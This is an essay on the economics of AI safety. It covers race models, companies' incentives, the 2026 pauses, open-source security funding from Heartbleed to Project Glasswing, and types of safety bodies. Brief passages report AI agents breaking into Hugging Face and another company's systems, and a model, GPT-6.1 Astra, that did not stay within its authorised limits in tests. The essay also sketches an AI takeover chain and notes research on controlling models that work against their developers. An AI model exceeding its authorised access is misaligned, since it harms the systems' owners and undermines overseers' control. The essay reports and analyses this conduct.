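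All three formulas start from how much each contributor does, so they can miss harm from interactions between systems. Two companies' agents might both pass their tests and still cause trouble when they negotiate with each other. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) reviewed research connecting AI safety with AI ethics and found only six papers on why safe individual systems may not be safe together. A developer can test its own agents thoroughly without learning much about these failures. Studying them requires access to several companies' systems at once, which no single developer can provide.

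## Would AI companies provide enough safety on their own?

AI companies do a lot of safety work that no law requires. They test their models for dangerous abilities, pay outsiders to find weaknesses and publish research that their rivals can use. For some kinds of safety, profit may be enough of a motive that governments and industry bodies have little to add. It is much less likely to be enough to prevent harms that fall mainly on third parties or that cost more than a company could ever pay.

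### What a company gains from safety

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) lists three commercial reasons to do safety research: it can improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation and make its products more useful. The best example of the third is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training steers the model towards the kind they prefer. Researchers first developed it as a safety technique, but it also trained models to answer a request instead of just continuing the text, which is a large part of why people pay for chatbots.

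Safety can also open up new markets. A hospital won't buy a surgical robot that fails on unusual patients, so a developer that solves this problem can sell to customers its rivals can't. Failures can damage a company's reputation, as happened to Microsoft when its newly launched Bing Chat took on a persona called Sydney and threatened users.

A stock-market listing should strengthen these incentives, because a share price reflects future profits as well as current ones. If a company is worth $1 trillion, a scandal that lowers its share price by 1% costs its owners $10 billion, which would pay for a lot of testing. But investors may also punish a company for releasing a model late, and they can see a delay more easily than a disaster that didn't happen.

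Liability makes companies take account of people who aren't their customers. Suppose a precaution costs $4 million and removes a 1% chance of $500 million in harm. It prevents $5 million of harm on average, so a company that would have to pay for all the harm takes the precaution. No regulator has to work out which precautions are worthwhile. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) describes a growing number of wrongful-death lawsuits against AI companies, including OpenAI and Google, alleging that their chatbots encouraged users to harm themselves.

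A company with a large market share also keeps more of the benefit of its own research. It may therefore pay for safety work by itself, like the company described earlier that had the most at stake, and a few large companies might do more safety research than many small ones. However, large companies still don't take the benefit to the public into account, and a company whose customers have no alternative has less to fear from a scandal.

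### The case against slowing down

Some people who want safer AI think slowing its development would be a mistake. The Center for Data Innovation's *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress*, published in September 2026, responds to a warning from Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic. Coxon said people building advanced AI believe it could kill everybody by the end of the decade. Anthropic's head of alignment science agreed with the warning and put the chance of human extinction within ten years at more than 10%.

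The Center, a technology-policy think tank, objects that nobody has the data to calculate such a figure. Extinction would require a long chain of events. An AI system would have to become far more capable, develop goals that conflict with human interests and gain enough freedom and resources to act on them. People would have to fail to stop it, and it would have to overcome every remaining physical and institutional obstacle. Researchers have demonstrated parts of this chain, but only in controlled settings. The Center compares the warnings to the fear that the Large Hadron Collider would create a black hole that swallowed the Earth.

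The Center is right that 10% isn't a measurement, but the same lack of data would undermine an estimate of 0.1%. The collider is also a poor comparison, because physicists could point to cosmic rays that had hit the Earth with more energy for billions of years without destroying it. Advanced AI has no similar natural precedent. OpenAI's agents had broken into a real company's systems two months before the Center wrote about controlled settings.

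Its other main argument is stronger. More capable AI could help researchers find software vulnerabilities, test safeguards and understand how models work, so limiting AI's capabilities would also deprive them of better tools. Whether this justifies developing AI faster depends on how quickly those tools improve compared with how quickly the danger grows.

The Center doesn't expect companies to do everything themselves, though. It wants serious investment in security, testing and monitoring, and a national programme that uses AI for cyber defence. Someone can therefore oppose a slowdown and still think that safety needs public money.

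### What a company leaves out

A company has little reason to consider how its safety work benefits its rivals or the public, as the earlier example of five companies showed. Liability can make it consider harm to the public, but not the full cost of the largest harms, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion could cause a $20 trillion disaster, and a $5 billion precaution would cut the chance of that disaster by 0.1 percentage points. The precaution would prevent $20 billion of harm on average, four times its cost. But because the company can lose only $1 trillion, the precaution would save it an average of just $1 billion, so it is better off financially taking the risk. Compulsory insurance would increase the damages that could be paid, but only up to what insurers could afford.

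Courts can also fail to make companies pay for smaller harms. In the earlier example, if victims could prove their case for only 60% of the harm, the $4 million precaution would save the company just $3 million, so the company wouldn't take it. Proof is especially difficult when several companies' agents cause damage together, because it may not be clear whose agent was at fault.

Liability may even discourage companies from looking for dangers in their products. Delaney and colleagues point out that a court may be more likely to find a company negligent if its own research had shown how its product could be unsafe. A company that never did the research can more easily claim it didn't know about the danger.

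### A simple race

Safety work takes time, so competitors can get ahead. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race in which careful developers pay for safety procedures and move more slowly than developers that skip them. The careless developers risk a disaster that, in this model, harms only themselves.

A simplified version has two companies and ignores the direct cost of safety procedures. The first company to finish wins 100, and companies moving at the same speed have an equal chance of winning. A company that hurries beats a careful one but has a 30% chance of a disaster. A company that has a disaster wins nothing, and its rival takes the prize unless it has a disaster too.

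| This company | Its rival | Expected winnings if a disaster ruins only the company that caused it | Expected winnings if a disaster ruins both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is careful | Is careful | 50 | 50 |
| Hurries | Is careful | 70 | 70 |
| Is careful | Hurries | 30 | 0 |
| Hurries | Hurries | 45.5 | 24.5 |

Each company does better by hurrying, whatever its rival does, so both hurry and end up with 45.5 each instead of 50. If a disaster ruins both, they end up with only 24.5 each, and neither has a reason to slow down alone even then.

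If the chance of disaster were above 50%, a company would no longer gain by hurrying while its rival was careful. But if a disaster would ruin both companies and the rival were already hurrying, the company would gain nothing by being careful, however high the risk.

People may also hurry for reasons other than a calculation of risk. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development progressed faster and paid more at first, but it built up a risk that could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Attitudes to risk didn't fully explain unsafe choices, which also depended on participants' early choices, their opponents' choices and their fear of falling behind. This is some evidence that a race can make people careless, but a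 game can't show how a company's board would behave. Players also bore the risk of their own choices, so the experiment doesn't show whether people are more careless with other people's safety.

### Three companies and one catastrophe

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies that would all lose everything in a catastrophe. They compete for a commercial prize, which a company is more likely to win if it develops advanced AI sooner. Each company chooses how much of its computing power to use for making AI more capable. Slower development gives safety research more time to reduce the danger.

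Suppose that if all three companies took an extra month, the lower risk of catastrophe would raise the expected value of each by 6%. With Gan's settings for the other effects, an extra month would change one company's expected value by roughly these amounts:

| | Only this company takes the month | All three take it |
|---|---|---|
| Lower risk of catastrophe | +2% | +6% |
| Profits arrive later | −0.25% | −0.25% |
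| Worse odds of winning the prize | −2.5% | 0 |
| Total | −0.75% | +5.75% |

Each of the three companies wants them all to wait a month, but none wants to wait alone. If one did, each of its rivals would gain about 3.25%, because the risk would fall and the rival's odds of winning would rise. A company will wait alone only if a month in which all three waited would be worth at least 8.25%. A rule that bound all three would make them wait whenever that shared month was worth more than 0.25%.

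The difference becomes very large over the whole race, which in the model runs from AI that can do the engineering work of AI research to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

| | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule that allows at most 12 months' delay | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule with no limit on delay | 69 months | 6% |

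If only one company slows to the pace of the unlimited rule, the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. That drop is about 27% of the reduction the rule would achieve by binding all three companies.

More competitors make the race more dangerous in Gan's main version of the model, where the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two companies and 81% with four. This supports the earlier argument for having a few large companies, although the model leaves out what customers lose when they have fewer companies to choose from.

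The direction of these results is more credible than their size. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, and isn't an estimate from data. If the chance at full speed is 25% instead, the common rule cuts it to about 4%. Surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5% to 10%, and below about 12% the model can't reproduce the racing speed it assumes. (The surveys don't ask specifically about a race at full speed, which should be more dangerous than average.)

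The model also can't show that competition is why companies move as fast as they do. Gan assumed that racing companies devote half of their computing power to making AI more capable, then set the strength of competition to produce that choice. The model also omits most of the optimists' case, since its companies can't change how much they spend on safety, earn nothing from customers during the race and never face a lawsuit. But the common rule maximises the companies' joint value and leaves out the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else. Counting that harm could justify going even slower.

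The disagreement with the Center for Data Innovation depends on another assumption in the calibration, that safety knowledge builds up equally fast however capable AI becomes. Delay is useful in the model only because this knowledge builds up over time. If better AI greatly speeds up safety research, as the Center hopes, waiting is less useful than these figures suggest. If safety research achieved nothing, companies would not slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule.

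In the model, companies would also slow down if they all immediately published their discoveries about making AI more capable, because nobody could then get ahead. This result needs even more caution, because the model covers only the danger that people lose control of AI, not the danger that criminals might use the published discoveries.

### What companies have published

Delaney and colleagues tested their account of companies' incentives against 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. The table shows some of the areas they covered.

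| Research area | Share of papers | What the company gains |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from human feedback | 39% | More helpful products |
| Understanding how models work internally | 24% | Possible clues to building better models |
| Robustness in unfamiliar situations | 13% | Customers with more at stake |
| Safety evaluations | 11% | Evidence to show regulators and the public |
| Simple models built to misbehave, so that researchers can study them | 1% | Little, and possible bad publicity |
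| Safe interactions between AI systems | 0% | More dependable agents, but blame for failures is hard to assign |
| Controlling models that may be working against their developers | 0% | Little, beyond being able to use such models |

The companies mostly published research that could improve their products. Research on how models work internally is a partial exception, because its commercial benefits are indirect. Anthropic wrote most of those papers, and the study suggests that the company's values and history may explain this better than commercial incentives do.

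These figures are out of date, and some of the gaps have narrowed. The study predicted that companies would continue to neglect research on models built to misbehave, interactions between systems, and new designs that would be safe from the start. It said Anthropic might keep working on the first, and Anthropic has since published several pieces on it. The study's search terms also missed some of DeepMind's research on interactions between systems.

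A larger and newer study, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025), counted papers by five companies and six American universities from January 2020 to March 2025. Its totals imply that about 15% of the companies' papers on generative AI and 12% of the universities' were on safety and reliability. But only 4% of company papers dealt with high-stakes subjects such as medical and financial uses, misinformation and persuasion.

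Strauss and colleagues attribute much of this to commercial incentives. A company has little reason to publicise harm from its own products, and it controls the records that outsiders would need to study that harm. This explanation is plausible, but the figure for universities was also only 6%. Giving outsiders better access to the records might therefore do more than persuading companies to study the subject themselves.

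*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), a more recent attempt to measure companies' safety work, used an AI model to classify publications by their titles. It found that the safety share was rising at OpenAI and falling at Anthropic. Readers pointed out that it had missed a separate website where Anthropic publishes much of its safety research. They also noted that companies keep secret most of their work on making models more capable. So even a perfect count of publications wouldn't show how a company divides its effort.

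### Promises and pauses in 2026

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce risks from AI, had seven experts grade nine companies' safety practices in summer 2026. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. You'd expect companies selling in the same markets to get similar grades if customers and courts forced them to be safe, so the wide gap suggests that much depends on what their leaders choose to do. Some of the gap may reflect how open the companies are rather than how safe, since the five that answered the Institute's survey were also the top five.

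Even the companies with the best grades have weakened their promises. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor. The Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned promises to pause on their own.

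A race model predicts this change. The new policy lets Anthropic continue when rivals are close behind, which is when a promise to pause is most valuable. The change doesn't prove that Anthropic cares less about safety, because a company that stops alone may achieve little while its rivals continue.

Later that year, the companies did pause some of their work. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic announced that it had stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. After further incidents in September, OpenAI announced a broader pause affecting its most capable models. Reuters reported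 that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

No law required these decisions, which slowed the companies while their rivals kept working. They are good evidence that companies can show restraint despite competition. But the training pauses came only after agents had reached places they shouldn't have, and the companies themselves decided what to stop and when to restart. That may be good enough for mistakes people can recover from, but to prevent a catastrophe, a company would have to stop beforehand.

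Companies have sometimes held back products or given up business without waiting for an accident. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own tests, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had already restricted access to their models' strongest hacking abilities. Anthropic also gave up a Pentagon contract rather than allow unrestricted use of its model, because it was concerned about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. But a company can't enforce such limits if it can't see how its model is used. When reporters later asked about the model's possible role in a deadly strike, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, admitted that he didn't know how the military had used it.

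Reputation can also push companies to match each other's safety measures. In September, Amodei called for companies to "pace the frontier" and committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman soon promised that OpenAI would do the same, the news agency ANI reported. Refusing would probably have hurt OpenAI's reputation. Outside evaluators could notice problems that a company would rather not publish, but their independence depends on who chooses and pays them. Delaney and colleagues warn that outside testers may make their tests too easy in order to keep their clients, as some financial auditors seem to have done.

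### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, each company agreed to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and to have an internal team check that the controls work. An outside auditor or evaluator and an independent board committee provide two further checks.

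The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and doesn't require companies to publish the results of their audits. It also doesn't limit how fast they develop AI, so in Gan's model it wouldn't slow the race. The audits could still reduce risk if they led companies to do more safety work. In the model, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54% when every company must raise safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power. It would fall further if the companies didn't respond to the lower danger by racing faster. The model doesn't include audits, so it can't show how often they would catch a dangerous fault before release.

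The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. This could conflict with competition law, which exists partly to stop rivals from making agreements that harm their customers. An agreement to delay new models would probably raise more serious concerns than one about how to test them. Companies that wanted to slow down together might therefore need the government's permission.

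Several companies say they would accept stronger limits if their rivals did too. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and that Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. But these offers depend on well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time under the same verifiable terms. No company has offered to pause before the others, and the proposals don't define what would start or end a pause.

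A company can make such an offer without giving anything up, but a company that sincerely wants every company to wait, and would lose by waiting alone, would probably make the same offer. The best way to tell whether the offer is sincere is to see whether the company supports binding rules when governments propose them. The Institute found that public statements about safety by leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI don't match their companies' positions on legislation.

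## What does paying for the security of shared software show?

The closest precedent for paying collectively for AI safety is open-source software, which anyone can read, copy and use for free. It appears in 96% of codebases, according to a Harvard Business School study quoted in The Decoder's *Open source and nearly 3000 developers are the digital foundation*. The code is a public good, but maintaining it takes people's working hours, which are a private good, and for years hardly anyone paid for them.

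### Heartbleed

OpenSSL is a free software library that encrypts data travelling between computers, such as the passwords people type into websites. LinuxInsider reported that most major commercial firms used it in 2014. That April, researchers announced a flaw called Heartbleed, which could reveal up to 64 kilobytes of a computer's memory to whoever was connected to it, according to ADTmag's *Learning from Heartbleed* (2014). That memory might contain passwords or encryption keys. OpenSSL's developers fixed the code quickly, but every organisation using it had to install the new version.

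OpenSSL had 11 developers, only one of them full-time. MIT Technology Review's *Where's the Next Heartbleed Bug Lurking* reported that their foundation had received $2,000 in donations the year before. The foundation also earned somewhat under $1 million from contracts, but WFIT's *Who Should Pay to Keep the Internet's Locks Secure* (2014) explains that this money paid for work on particular companies' needs. Companies were therefore willing to pay for work they needed themselves, but not for OpenSSL's general upkeep. ACM Queue estimated that $2,000 bought about 20 hours of a good programmer's time to look after more than half a million lines of code.

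Steve Marquess, who raised money for the foundation, thought OpenSSL needed at least six full-time developers. If each developer cost $150,000 a year and a thousand large companies split the bill, each company would pay $900 a year. Companies of that size could easily have afforded it, but each could free-ride on the others, and nobody had the job of collecting the money. Even in the week after the announcement, donations came to only about $9,000, mostly from individuals, according to ITPro's *OpenSSL founder warns more support and funding needed to prevent another Heartbleed*.

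More money came through the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that technology companies use to fund shared software. Xstore's *Heartbleed finally results in some resources for OpenSSL* (2014) reported that the foundation had arranged about $4 million over three years for underfunded projects. By March 2015 OpenSSL had four full-time developers, two of them on Linux Foundation fellowships. Marquess told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that the extra staff were one reason for a new batch of security fixes.

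So a fairly small amount of money bought better security, but the money came only after the damage. ACM Queue also warned that funding OpenSSL hadn't solved the wider problem. Attackers could still look for a weaker component elsewhere.

### Log4Shell and regular grants

In December 2021, a flaw known as Log4Shell was found in Log4j, a free component that Java programs use to keep a record of what they are doing. The flaw let an attacker take over a computer by getting it to record a specially written line of text. Many companies didn't know whether they used Log4j, because it had come inside other products. Dan Lorenc, head of the software-security company Chainguard, recalls in TechTarget's *Red Hat and IBM, Chainguard take on OSS security risk* (2026) that the fix appeared in public before anyone had privately discussed how to handle the flaw. Everybody then had to rush to respond at once,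 and attackers could read the fix too.

Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation project that began in 2022, makes regular grants instead of waiting for an emergency. It is part of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), in which companies work together on open-source security. Its grants pay for security engineers, audits and safer ways of releasing software, among other things. The Linux Foundation (2026) reports that Alpha-Omega had made more than 70 grants, totalling over $20 million, by March 2026. That is about $5 million a year, compared with about $1.3 million a year after Heartbleed.

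AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business and one of the project's funders, lists some results from 2025. Node.js, which runs many websites, fixed two serious flaws. The Python Software Foundation improved its detection of malicious software, and the operating system FreeBSD moved to a version of OpenSSL that will be supported until 2030. These improvements are useful, but the list doesn't show how many attacks they prevented or which improvements would have happened without the grants.

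Germany has instead used public money, setting up the Sovereign Tech Fund, now the Sovereign Tech Agency, in 2022 to pay for work on open-source components that many other programs depend on. Companies have most reason to fund software they use themselves, whereas a public agency can also support components that no rich company cares about. But German taxpayers are then paying for work that benefits users all over the world, so the funding depends on their continuing to think it worthwhile.

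It is hard to tell which approach gets more for the money. *A Toolkit for Measuring the Impacts of Public Funding* (2024) reviews ways to value work on open-source software and finds problems with every one it compares. Counting lines of code, for instance, ignores maintenance. A developer who removes 500 dangerous lines may do more for security than one who adds 5,000. Another method compares how much maintenance a project gets with how many people use it. That would probably have identified OpenSSL as under-maintained before Heartbleed, but there is little reliable data on who uses open-source software.

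### What would people pay without it?

The best-known estimate of what free software is worth comes from *The Value of Open Source Software*, a 2024 working paper by Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou. They drew on one dataset of code inside companies' products and another of code in websites. They used a standard formula to convert the number of lines in each package into programmers' time, and priced that time. Writing all the packages once would cost $4.15 billion. They multiplied the cost of each package by the estimated number of companies using it and got $8.8 trillion, which is what companies would spend if each had to write its own copy of every package it uses.

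The second figure is about 2,100 times the first. Suppose a package costs $100,000 to write and 2,000 companies use it. If it disappeared, the cost of replacing it would depend on who did the work.

| What happens next | Total that companies spend |
|---|---|
| One company rewrites it and gives it away | $100,000 |
| Every company writes its own version | $200 million |
| One company rewrites it and sells copies for $60 | $120,000 |

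Whitacre (2024), in *Questioning “The Value of Open Source Software”*, objects that the $8.8 trillion describes the second row, although the third is much more likely. An appendix to the working paper estimates the third at only $177 million. If Whitacre is right, companies would spend almost nothing extra without open-source software. He was looking for ways to fund open source, so he had no obvious reason to want a low figure.

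The objection is right, but $177 million also seems too low. Sellers who earned that much in total would recover less than a twentieth of the $4.15 billion it would cost to write the software, and a company with no competitors could charge far more than its costs. The true figure is probably well above $177 million and far below $8.8 trillion, a range too wide to help much in setting a budget.

None of these figures shows how much to spend on security anyway. Samuelson's rule depends on what *one more* audit or developer is worth, and software can be enormously valuable without another audit adding much. For that purpose, the more useful finding is how cheap the code is to write. Alpha-Omega's grants come to only about 0.1% of the $4.15 billion a year, so even a tenfold increase would be small compared with the cost of rebuilding the software. (Some companies also pay their own staff to work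 on it, which the grants leave out.)

### Finding flaws gets cheap

Before Heartbleed, too few people were looking for flaws in OpenSSL. By early 2026, AI had made it much easier to look for such flaws. AWS reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found more than 500 serious flaws in open-source software in an initial round of research. In March, seven organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, together gave $12.5 million to help maintainers handle the growing number of reports. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading developer of the Linux operating system, welcomed the help but said that grant funding alone wouldn't solve the problem.

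In April, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic wasn't willing to release to everyone because of its hacking abilities. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the example of a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, free software for handling video. Automated tests had run the flawed line of code five million times without catching the problem.

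Once a flaw is found, someone has to check that it is real and report it, the maintainers have to write and test a fix, and users have to install it. The next table shows how far Anthropic's open-source findings had got through these steps. Openwall (2026) recorded the reports and fixes for May, and the November figures come from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) and Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

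| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,083 |
| Known to be fixed | 97 | 217 |
| Fixed, as a share of those reported | 6% | 4% |

(The November figure for reports includes the 217 fixed flaws but leaves out duplicates and withdrawn findings.)

False alarms weren't the main reason for the low number of fixes in May. According to Anthropic's May update on *Project Glasswing* (2026), reviewers had checked 1,752 findings that the model rated as high or critical. They found that 91% were real and confirmed the rating for 62%. Anthropic had also only just sent many of the reports, so a backlog was to be expected. The later figures are harder to explain. Between 8 September and 2 November, the number of known fixes rose by only 15, while the number of possible flaws rose by nearly 12,000.

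VulnCheck, which sells security data, calls this a "staggering failure". But Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared VulnCheck's analysis with Anthropic's figures and found that only some of the criticism is justified. The public ledger doesn't include fixes that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco make to their own software. It probably also omits some fixes to open-source code, because VulnCheck's own search found 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, about twice the number of fixes in the ledger.

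The security expert Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without seeing the details. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold the details of unfixed flaws, but this means outsiders cannot check its largest claim, that partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first weeks.

VulnCheck also notes that attackers are known to have used only two of the 442 flaws, and so doubts that the rest were very dangerous. But the purpose of finding a flaw early is to fix it before attackers use it, so the small number of known attacks doesn't show how dangerous the rest were. The flaws that maintainers know about but haven't fixed are more worrying.

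### Who repairs them?

Flaws get fixed much faster when somebody is paid to fix them. Companies using another Anthropic model on their own code patched more than 2,100 flaws in about three weeks. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, found and fixed 271 while testing Mythos Preview. Firefox is open-source too, but Mozilla has paid staff. So the bottleneck seems to be a shortage of paid maintainers, not open-source code itself.

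AI has made that shortage worse by making it easier to search for flaws. OpenSSL's security team used to get about nine reports and enquiries a month and now gets around 70, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (2026). If each takes three hours to check, checking alone takes 210 hours a month, more than a full-time job. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, complained that different researchers were using the same AI tools and reporting the same flaws. The person who sends a report gets the credit if it is right, but the maintainer has to spend the time finding out, so the wasted time is an externality.

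Anthropic's own reviewers also fell behind. By October they had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws, so the company launched a tool that lets maintainers request a scan and check the results themselves. It had also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for them. Both steps get warnings out sooner, but they shift the checking from paid reviewers to maintainers, who may be volunteers.

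The early results from curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, aren't encouraging. Of 34 published reports from Anthropic, curl's maintainers decided that 19 weren't security flaws and six were minor, and they had yet to judge the other nine. Anthropic's claim that 94% of its findings are real covers only findings that have been through review. Curl is only one project, and its maintainers have been looking for flaws for years, so a scan of a neglected project might find more.

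AI might also help with repairs. Anthropic says many partners now use Mythos Preview to write patches, and announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it would shift its support from finding flaws towards fixing them. In *Introducing Project Glasswing*, Zemlin (2026) reports that Kroah-Hartman, who had been sceptical, called some AI-written patches "pretty good". But a maintainer still has to check that a patch doesn't break something else, especially in software that thousands of companies will install.

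### Cash and credits

The largest sums that AI companies announced in 2026 were mostly for access to their own products.

| Commitment | Cash | Credits and services |
|---|---|---|
| Joint grant, March | $12.5 million | – |
| Project Glasswing, April | $4 million | Up to $100 million |
| OpenAI's Daybreak, September | No separate figure | $1 billion |

Anthropic's $4 million consisted of $2.5 million for Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF and $1.5 million for the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains Log4j. The $2.5 million may be Anthropic's share of the $12.5 million grant from March, announced a second time. AWS says it contributed $2.5 million to that grant and lists five companies as funders. If all five gave equal amounts, Anthropic also gave $2.5 million, which is what it later announced for the same two recipients.

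Daybreak is OpenAI's programme for giving approved defenders access to its cybersecurity models. OpenAI promises $1 billion in subsidised access, training, technical support and partnerships for organisations that protect essential services in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* (2026) describes the $1 billion as credit for OpenAI's own products and reports that the company wants recipients to use it within six months. Eligible organisations include water utilities, electricity suppliers, local governments, small banks and open-source projects.

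A dollar of credit generally costs the company less than a dollar, because the company pays for the computing but not the profit margin included in the price. The credit may be worth less than a dollar to the recipient too. In cash, $1 billion would pay for 5,000 security engineers for a year at $200,000 each. A small utility that gets credits instead can scan its old software, but it may have nobody to act on the results. After six months, it may also have to start paying for a tool its staff now rely on or stop using it, so the credits are partly a way to win customers.

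Credits can still be useful. Zemlin, who runs the Linux Foundation, argues that maintainers will adopt these tools widely only if they are free. OpenAI had earlier offered up to $1 million in credits, access and technical help to American water systems that had been under attack. Help Net Security reports that the teams involved developed patches and confirmed that the patches worked, without interrupting the water supply. Credits seem most useful when they come with people who can help use them. OpenAI is trying this with an organisation that shares threat information among American public bodies, but hasn't said how many defenders the first group includes.

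On 27 August, a week before the Daybreak commitment, more than 100 companies signed an open letter calling for a worldwide effort on cyber defence. Signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google (Crellin, 2026, *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats*). The letter, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, asks AI companies for "significant funding", access and training. It asks governments to fund cyber defence, starting with essential services that lack staff or money. But it sets no amounts or deadlines, so a company could sign without committing to spend anything.

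Some signatories would also profit if governments took the advice and bought more AI security products. A critic quoted in CPO Magazine wants public money to go to basic precautions first, such as keeping backups and disconnecting from the public internet the small computers that control industrial equipment. This seems sensible for most water utilities, because an attacker who can already reach a pump's controls online doesn't need the kind of subtle flaw that an AI model may find in its software.

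### Repairs for paying members

Companies have pledged far more for repairs they can sell. IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat announced Project Lightwell, a $5 billion effort with 20,000 engineers to fix flaws in the open-source software their business customers use. That sum is 400 times the joint grant in March. The figures aren't strictly comparable, since IBM and Red Hat are counting staff they already employ, but the difference is what you'd expect if companies invest more readily in a club good than in a public one.

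Athena, a coalition led by Chainguard, is even more like a club. Its members share the flaws they find, and Chainguard privately repairs the affected software. Members can use the repaired versions before the flaws become public, while a hospital outside the coalition is still running the faulty version.

Club money can still pay for a public good if the repairs eventually reach everyone. Both projects say they coordinate with the original code's maintainers. If the maintainers accept a fix, everyone can use it, including companies that paid nothing. How well this works will depend on how quickly fixes reach the original code and whether maintainers have time to review them.

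Two other efforts try to fix flaws for everyone from the start. The Linux Foundation's Akrites project aims to set up a shared emergency team for open-source software. The US government's Gold Eagle programme is meant to gather reports of flaws and speed up patching, using resources that federal agencies already have. Both began only in mid-2026, so it is too early to judge them.

### How far does the comparison hold for AI?

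The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit behind OpenAI, wants a similar network of institutions for AI. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba compares it to the fire brigades, testing laboratories and building codes that made fire and electricity safer. He says OpenAI's early team thought a good outcome depended mainly on solving the technical problem of alignment, but the Foundation now considers this only one part of the task. Its plans, which include more than $130 million in grants, cover areas such as cyber defence and independent tests of AI models.

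The software precedent fits some of this work well. A free tool for testing AI models could end up like OpenSSL, with thousands of users and nobody paying for its upkeep. Defences outside the models, such as protection for hospital networks, are largely ordinary cybersecurity. For work like this, the history suggests funding maintenance before a disaster, and funding people who can fix faults as well as tools that find them.

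The comparison with shared software fits less well for faults in the models themselves. Anyone with the skill can repair OpenSSL, because its code is public. If the maintainers are too slow, a company can fix its own copy and offer the fix to everyone else. A bank that finds a dangerous fault in a model it rents from OpenAI or Anthropic can add checks around the model or stop using it, but only the developer can change the model. The fault may also be a tendency the model picked up in training, with no single line of code to correct, and training it away can change how the model behaves elsewhere.

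Rented AI models are in some ways easier to deal with than free software. Nobody had a duty to maintain OpenSSL, whereas a rented model has an owner with customers, income and something to lose in court. The owner can also update the model for everyone at once. By contrast, Gunnar Hellekson of Red Hat told TechTarget that the largest American companies take more than 40 days on average to install a critical software patch. Donors therefore have less need to pay for repairs to rented models than to free software, though somebody may have to make the owners do the repairs.

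Models that anyone can download are more like open-source software, since outsiders can retrain them to be safer, but outsiders can also remove their safeguards. A company that uses OpenSSL wants to install security fixes because flaws put its own data at risk. A criminal who has downloaded a model without safeguards has no reason to replace it with a safer one, and nobody can take it back, so pooling money to improve the next version won't fix his copy.

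Developers that rent out their models could also face a backlog like the one in open source. If outside evaluators learned to find faults in AI models as cheaply as Mythos Preview finds them in software, a developer might get thousands of reports. Only its own staff could change the model, so hiring more engineers elsewhere wouldn't help. Paying for more evaluations would then do little for safety unless the developer also had a reason to act on the results.

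## Who should do the safety work?

An AI safety body's usefulness depends on how closely it can examine developers' models and whether it can make developers act on the faults it finds. It also depends on whom the body answers to, because they may want some findings kept private. Aviation, nuclear power, electricity and genetics each produced a different kind of safety body. AI has versions of three of these, and people have proposed a version of the fourth.

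| | Present form in AI | What it can see | What it can compel | Whom it answers to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government body | UK AI Security Institute | What developers agree to show it | Nothing | Ministers |
| Industry body | Frontier Model Forum | What its members share | Very little | Its members |
| Independent tester | METR | What developers agree to show it | Nothing | Its board and donors |
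| Public laboratory | Proposals only | Its own work, and models anyone can download | Nothing | Whoever funds it |

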